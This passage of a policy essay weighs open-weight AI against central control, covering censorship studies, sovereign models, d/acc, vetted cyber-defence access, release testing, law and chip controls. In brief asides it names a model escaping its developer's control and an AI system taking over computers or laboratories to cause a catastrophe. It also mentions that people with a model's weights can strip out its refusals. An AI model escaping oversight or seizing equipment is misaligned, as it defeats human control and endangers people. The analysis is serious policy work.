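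Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A shift from income taxes to taxes on AI companies would be a warning sign, though an imperfect one, since Norway treats its citizens very well despite its oil revenue.

Drago and Laine still want ordinary people to have wide access to AI, at first as tools that make workers more productive and later as systems that serve each individual user. They also want stronger defences against catastrophe, partly because security threats give governments a reason to centralise control. Unlike Zuckerberg, they think people need a continuing economic role and stronger democratic institutions as well as a good assistant.

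### The internet under autocracies

The internet is the closest recent example of a cheap, general-purpose tool that spread to citizens and governments at about the same time. Many people expected it to weaken dictators. In 2000 President Clinton said China's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail jelly to a wall.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of where fast mobile internet had arrived between 2008 and 2017. People's approval of their government fell when they got mobile internet, apparently because they learned more about corruption. This happened only where the government did not censor the internet, so similar technology had different political effects depending on who controlled the network.

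Even uncensored access may do little unless people have a reason to use it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang describe an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom received free software for getting round the censors. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Students who also got a temporary incentive to read foreign news kept reading it after the incentive ended, and their views of the government became more critical.

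Censors seem to care most about whether people can act together. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) compared Chinese social media posts before and after censorship, and found that censors often left up harsh criticism of leaders but removed posts that might bring crowds together. This fits the earlier ratio, because a million citizens with a power of 1 each can match a state with a power of 1 million only if they coordinate. A government can therefore let people keep their tools and concentrate on stopping them from coordinating.

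Controlling the internet doesn't always keep a government in power. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for five days, and President Mubarak still fell within two weeks of the shutdown. But AI could make censorship cheaper, because software can scan every message without a large staff. Governments can also regulate AI assistants, and China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. A model on a dissident's own computer would escape such a rule, though the dissident would still need a network to reach anybody else.

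### Dependence on foreign models

The case for open weights is stronger when the aim is to depend less on a supplier. In June 2026 many businesses and governments discovered how dependent they were. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning, some in the middle of a task. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

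Allies also tend not to rely on promises for long. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Most countries can't do the same with AI by training a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski think these countries can instead afford a national data centre that runs open or licensed models for the government and essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than ten million dollars.

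If a country has stored a model's weights and has machines to run them, a foreign government can't switch the model off. But it can block chip sales, and about 70% of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The next model may also never become public, since China, which makes the best open models, could decide to keep future ones at home. Open weights therefore protect a country better against a sudden cut-off than against gradually falling behind.

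### Which benefits need open weights?

A private customer may also want to avoid a supplier's rules. Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help write a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Someone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, including those that protect other people. A closed supplier with looser rules would also satisfy most customers, but it could change those rules at any time.

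Open models push prices down because any company with suitable machines can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. Competition between closed suppliers can also lower prices, but they could stop competing on price if only two or three were left. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI that open models let universities and small companies do research they could not otherwise afford. It added that many would still lack the data and computing power to benefit, and that lost sales might discourage developers from investing in new models.

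Outside researchers can scrutinise a model more easily if they have its weights, though they may also need the training data to explain its behaviour. A developer can let outside researchers examine a closed model, but it then chooses who gets to criticise it.

| Benefit | Is affordable access to a closed model enough? |
|---|---|
| Help with everyday tasks | Yes |
| Lower prices | Usually, while several suppliers compete |
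| Freedom from a supplier's rules | Only while the supplier allows it |
| Outside scrutiny | Partly, if the developer cooperates |
| Protection against a foreign cut-off | No. It takes stored weights and the machines to run them |
| A check on those with the most computing power | No, and open weights are not enough either |

Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power depends on the last row. AI could help citizens follow what their government is doing, organise and argue their case, but most of the restraint on the powerful would still have to come from elections, courts, taxes and competition law. Those institutions are easier to build while the powerful still need people. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, so voters could decide what to do with the money. Citizens may likewise get a better share of the income from AI if they settle the terms while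 employers and governments still depend on their work.

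## What lies between release to everyone and control by a few?

Governments and developers have options between publishing every model and handing AI to a small committee. They can speed up defences, let defenders use a tool first, test models before release, or control the computers that models run on. These policies rest on different assumptions, and some of them give a person or institution control.

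### Building defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, set out the best-known plan for speeding up defence in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He judges a technology by whether it makes protecting people easier than harming them, and by whether it spreads power or concentrates it. A medieval castle protects only the people its lord lets in, while a handgun spreads power but makes people easier to kill. Buterin wants inventors to focus on technologies that both favour protection and spread power.

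His examples include air filters, cheap disease tests, vaccines that any well-equipped hospital could make from published instructions, and home solar panels that keep working when the grid fails. In computing, he favours secure chips in phones and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are citizens without revealing who they are. To counter misinformation, he likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

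Buterin also has a political reason for preferring defence. He thinks Switzerland could sustain its decentralised government partly because mountains made it hard to invade, while the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. Afghanistan is mountainous too, so terrain can't be the whole explanation. In a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), he criticises people who want to spread AI widely but neglect defence. He argues that where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently. If he is right, spreading AI widely without strengthening defence may not prevent the concentration of power that supporters of wide access fear.

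The idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive predates Buterin. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford distinguished three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another: making it safer, defending against its effects, or replacing it. Buterin added the second axis, which rules out defences that depend on a powerful centre.

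D/acc doesn't require obedience to a central authority, because inventors and funders decide what to build. But profit doesn't reliably lead them to build defences. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that safety is a public good and that the makers of covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

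One remedy that Buterin has worked on is quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations. If donors give amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + ...)².

A hundred people who give $1 each therefore bring the project $10,000, including $9,900 from the fund, while one person who gives $100 brings it only that $100. The formula rewards projects that help many people a little, as air filters do. But Buterin reports complaints that it turns into a popularity contest, in which obscure software that many other programs rely on gets nothing. OpenSSL was such software before Heartbleed. His newer scheme, deep funding, is meant to correct this. Jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and AI models extend their judgments to all the other projects.

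He also considers making the owners of computers or laboratories legally liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every owner a reason to improve security, but a rural clinic that can't afford a security team could do little to avoid a lawsuit.

Nielsen raises a more basic objection, that some future technology may be what he calls a "recipe for ruin", trivial to make and able to threaten civilisation. He argues that the only sensible strategy is probably to avoid discovering such a recipe, and d/acc has no method for deciding which discoveries to avoid. He thinks d/acc makes very good sense if no such recipes exist.

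### When a shield makes war more likely

Defensive technology can also be dangerous if only one side has it, and missile defence is the standard example. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. A shield that can shoot down 95 warheads is almost useless against all 1,000. But if the attacker has the shield, only five of the victim's remaining 100 warheads get through. The shield therefore makes it safer to strike first, and the other country may respond by building more missiles or by planning to fire them sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

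The objection applies where peace depends on the threat of retaliation. A government whose own networks could not be hacked, for example, might hack its rivals more freely. Air filters don't raise this problem, because fear of being infected in return is not what stops most people from spreading disease. Nielsen adds that the labels "offensive" and "defensive" are ambiguous, since countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive. It helps to ask who will have a technology and whose retaliation it would weaken, as well as what it does.

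### Who gets the head start?

Developers can give defenders time by letting approved people use a powerful model before the public does. The case for this vetted access assumes that defenders can do a lot with equal or better tools, but not that everyone should have them. Project Glasswing, which led large software makers to disclose many more flaws, is one example. By June 2026 it had about 200 members, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each new member had to meet security requirements.

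Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need tools of this quality. With 200 members, the project had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. The company said it could not offer the same abilities to the public until it had much stronger safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

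OpenAI's programme admits more people but gives them different levels of access. In April 2026 the company began expanding it to thousands of individual security professionals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Access is meant to depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask for. CyberScoop reported that the programme became part of a larger one called Daybreak, whose most capable tier required stronger proof of identity and closer oversight of accounts. Daybreak now has a "Blue" tier, recommended for most defenders, and a "Red" tier, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

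Every extra member also adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. With 200 members, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% a year, while 200,000 members would produce about 20 leaks a year. The developer can at least spot the misuse and close the account, which it couldn't do with a downloaded model.

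Organisations without a security team to apply for access or act on the results are the most likely to miss out. OpenAI has tried to reach them with $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks and open-source software (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*). They can also hire an approved security firm, which uses the model on their behalf without giving them direct access (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). This could help a clinic more than its own account would, because the firm supplies staff as well as a model. It does little for independent researchers or for anyone in a country that the developer refuses to serve.

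The company that sells the model also decides who counts as a defender. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains that Anthropic has every financial incentive to restrict its best models and presents the restrictions as safety measures, though he accepts that some may be justified. An independent body could set the criteria for access and hear appeals, which would remove part of this conflict of interest without opening the model to everyone.

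### Unfinished models for the government

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg proposes giving the government a head start. Leading laboratories would share training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and provide engineers to help use them. Officials could then find and repair flaws in critical systems before the finished model came out. Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review period because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign rivals get ahead.

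The head start would then last only as long as the rest of the training, which could be much less time than it takes to secure a power grid. An early checkpoint is also weaker than the finished model, so defenders using it would miss some of the flaws that attackers could later find. Zuckerberg does allow for longer delays when American laboratories lead by more than a few months.

A government that finds software flaws can also keep them secret and use them for spying. The United States already has a formal process in which agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Early access to every leading model would give those agencies many more flaws to choose from. Checkpoint sharing therefore requires trusting the state, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that officials were repairing most of the flaws they found. Hospitals abroad would depend on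 American officials to pass the repairs on.

Zuckerberg also wants laboratories to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which is hard to reconcile with his promise of a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users do. He says Meta will let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them. That does limit his discretion, though less than it would elsewhere, because he controls the company.

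### Measuring what a release adds

One option is to test each model before deciding whether to release it. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that release decisions should depend on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They asked analysts to specify the threat, establish what risk and defences exist without open models, and then assess the evidence that the release adds risk and how easily people could defend against that added risk. They applied this test to earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that most had not done enough to show how much risk open models added.

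Measuring how much risk a release adds to what already exists is useful because it stops people from blaming a model for instructions that anyone could already find in a library. The method can support either side, since the same calculation can show that a release is dangerous. But the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a harmful project with a search engine, and each new open model multiplies that chance by 1.2. Each increase looks small compared with the previous model, but after ten releases the chance is about 12%. A regulator who always used the latest model as the baseline would approve all ten, so somebody also has to compare each model with a fixed starting point.

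The number of people with access also matters, because small increases in each person's chance of success add up. Kapoor and colleagues often found a lack of evidence that a release adds risk, but this does not show that it adds none. The burden of proof matters a great deal when a release is permanent.

### What the law allows

European law allows developers to publish model weights. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, exempts them from some paperwork if they release a model under a free licence. They lose that exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model,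 but this would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Thresholds of this kind go out of date quickly. Buterin makes the point about SB 1047, a failed California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, then among the best, for about $6 million. By the usual method of estimation, V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is also below the European line. (The Commission can add models below the line to the list.)

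American law is less settled. A federal export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In the autumn of 2026 developers could still publish weights without a federal licence, as Meta did in October. Congress was by then considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). A Senate draft, by contrast, would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

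Anthropic wrote its own bill, which would let the government halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing at least $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to order the halt. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the laboratories might pay the independent evaluators who judge the risk.

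These limits would make it hard for a president to shut down a company out of spite. But requiring an imminent risk works better for closed models than open ones, because a court can stop a closed model when an attack is close but has to stop an open one before release, when nobody may yet be planning an attack.

The Constitution may limit any such law. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never reached a final decision. Weights are lists of numbers that nobody reads, so they may not count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the matter unclear but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues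 (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of the Democrats' AI legislation was still unclear.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain instead of a ban. Laboratories want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators had passed each one. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, because the models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals can copy the laboratories' best work.

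### Controlling the chips

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare these chips to the enriched uranium in a bomb. They suggest tracking the chips and disabling any that are moved to an unapproved place.

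Such controls are most useful before anybody publishes the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Running a large downloaded model still requires powerful computers, so governments could require companies that rent out those computers to check their customers. But buyers evade controls on the chips themselves. According to Lau and colleagues, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

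Controlling hardware also becomes less effective over time, because a given capability needs less computing power as methods and chips improve. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. He regards hardware control as a temporary measure that gives people time to build defences.

Buterin also disagrees with Zuckerberg and Amodei about whom to restrict. Zuckerberg and Amodei support American controls that slow foreign laboratories. Buterin objects that such controls depend on trusting one side, and that using them to win a race could combine the dangers of racing with those of centralisation. He would rather limit everybody equally. That would require agreement between governments that distrust each other, whereas the United States and a few allies can restrict exports by themselves.

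### Non-proliferation or resilience?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach, known as non-proliferation, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Toner, they argue that it becomes harder to enforce as models get cheaper. They add that one leak can defeat it. They also argue, as the July letter does, that relying on a few companies' systems creates single points of failure.

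Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences closer to the harm. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can detect that the same message is going to thousands of strangers and links to a fake bank. Improving the filter protects people whichever model the criminal used, even if the criminal used no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, and they expect it to have time to work because organisations usually take decades to change how they operate around a new technology.

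That expectation is the weakest part of their case. A bank may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can start using a new model immediately. Slow adoption could therefore hold back defenders more than attackers, as it did when volunteer maintainers fell behind in 2026. Still, no surge in exploited software flaws followed, and restricting a model would not have given those volunteers more time.

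The case for non-proliferation is stronger when the harm is too severe to learn from by trial and error. Developers can improve a mail filter each time it fails, but the first engineered pandemic might kill millions. Even then, if a restriction will only work for a while, governments need to use that time to build other defences, such as systems that clean the air in buildings. Otherwise they will face the same danger later, with fewer remedies available.

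### Is central control the lesser evil?

All of this assumes that a defence will eventually be ready. The hardest case is a cheap weapon with no possible defence. Bostrom considered four remedies in that case: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He thought the first two had limited prospects and concentrated on the others. Policing would stop individuals and small groups, and global governance would stop states. To illustrate how far policing might go, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while a computer checked the recordings in real time for signs that someone was building a weapon.

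An online post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that a monopoly on the technology would be necessary and tolerable. It would be necessary because mutual deterrence breaks down as more actors hold such weapons, so a central authority must get the technology first and keep others from building it. Preparing for each threat would not be enough, because an attacker can release two pathogens at once or choose the one weapon nobody has prepared for. The monopoly would be tolerable because ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and most other things, through systems the authority had filtered.

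According to the post, AI will make goods so cheap that a few generous rulers could easily afford to keep everyone else comfortable. If other rulers wanted to get rid of people who were no longer useful, the generous ones could threaten to retaliate with the same weapons.

The claim about two pathogens is too strong, since clean air would slow both if they were airborne. But the post is right that a single weapon without a remedy would be enough to defeat a policy of relying on defence. Its step from generous rulers to comfort for everyone is more doubtful. In a reply to the post, one critic objects that many people enjoy power over others, often more than they enjoy being kind. The post uses North Korea to show that a weak party with nuclear weapons can protect itself, but the critic uses it as an example of what rulers do to subjects who have no such weapons.

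The critic concludes that cheap offensive weapons are good, because the powerful began to respect the masses when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. This goes further than the history supports. Cheap muskets spread for more than a century before armies needed a larger share of the people, and even then those who served did not always gain political rights. The critic also assumes that a few attackers could harm the strongest powers but not defeat them. Even if that is true, the harm could include killing millions of bystanders. A population can also threaten its rulers with a general strike, which does not require giving every member the means to start a pandemic.

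Some invented figures show what the choice depends on. Each row gives the yearly chance of a devastating attack and the yearly chance of a tyranny that nobody can remove. The last column gives the chance of at least one of them within 50 years.

| | Devastating attack, per year | Lasting tyranny, per year | Either one within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No central control | 0.5% | 0% | 22% |
| Central control with weak checks | 0.1% | 0.5% | 26% |
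| Central control with strong checks | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

Central control makes attacks much rarer in both of the last two rows, but it is worth having only if the checks on it are strong. The first row understates the risk of tyranny under wide distribution, since tyranny can arise without a monopoly on AI. The comparison also treats mass death and tyranny as equally bad. Someone who thinks that people could eventually overthrow a tyranny, or that mass death is worse than living under one, should accept more central control.

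A tyranny over the whole world might not fall. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian governments weaken partly because their subjects and officials can see freer and richer countries abroad, and a world government would leave them no other country to compare it with. Whoever controls a dangerous technology can also cause the disaster they are supposed to prevent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 one of its military laboratories accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk.

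Buterin asked his social media followers whether they would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or delay it by a decade for everyone. A majority chose delay in each of the nine versions of the question. Nielsen points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency developer are likely to dislike central authority. A delay for everyone would also need an enforcer, though an enforcer that holds back the technology has less power to abuse than a group that is alone in using it.

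### Who checks the controllers?

One of Buterin's proposals would enforce such a delay without relying on any single government. Large AI chips would contain a lock that lets them run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all sign an approval every week. The approval would be the same for every chip, so nobody could stop a rival's machines and keep their own running. He would use the lock only in an emergency, to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

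The number of signatures required determines which mistakes are likely. Suppose that each body has an 80% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency, and a 5% chance of refusing for a bad reason in an ordinary year. If the chips need all three signatures, a single refusal stops them, so there is a 99% chance that they stop in the emergency, but also a 14% chance per year that they stop for no good reason. If two signatures are enough, those chances fall to about 90% and 0.7%. These figures assume that the three bodies decide independently, which governments would try hard to stop them doing. Requiring all three signatures protects better against runaway AI, while requiring only two gives any single body less power to extort the world.

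Ordinary regulation usually exempts a country's own army, but a lock built into all chips would cover the army's too. It would still need inspectors, because a government that makes its own chips could leave the lock out. The other checks are more familiar, such as requiring courts to approve each restriction, requiring legislatures to renew it, and giving several separate bodies access to the strongest models. All of these checks work better if the list of restricted capabilities is short. Nuclear inspectors, for example, have to watch reactors and enrichment plants, but not people's homes.

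AI controls can be similarly limited as long as the most dangerous capabilities need a data centre. If those capabilities later run on a laptop, an authority that wants to keep them from everyone will have to know what is on everyone's laptop. Societies that have good defences by then can refuse such surveillance with much less risk.
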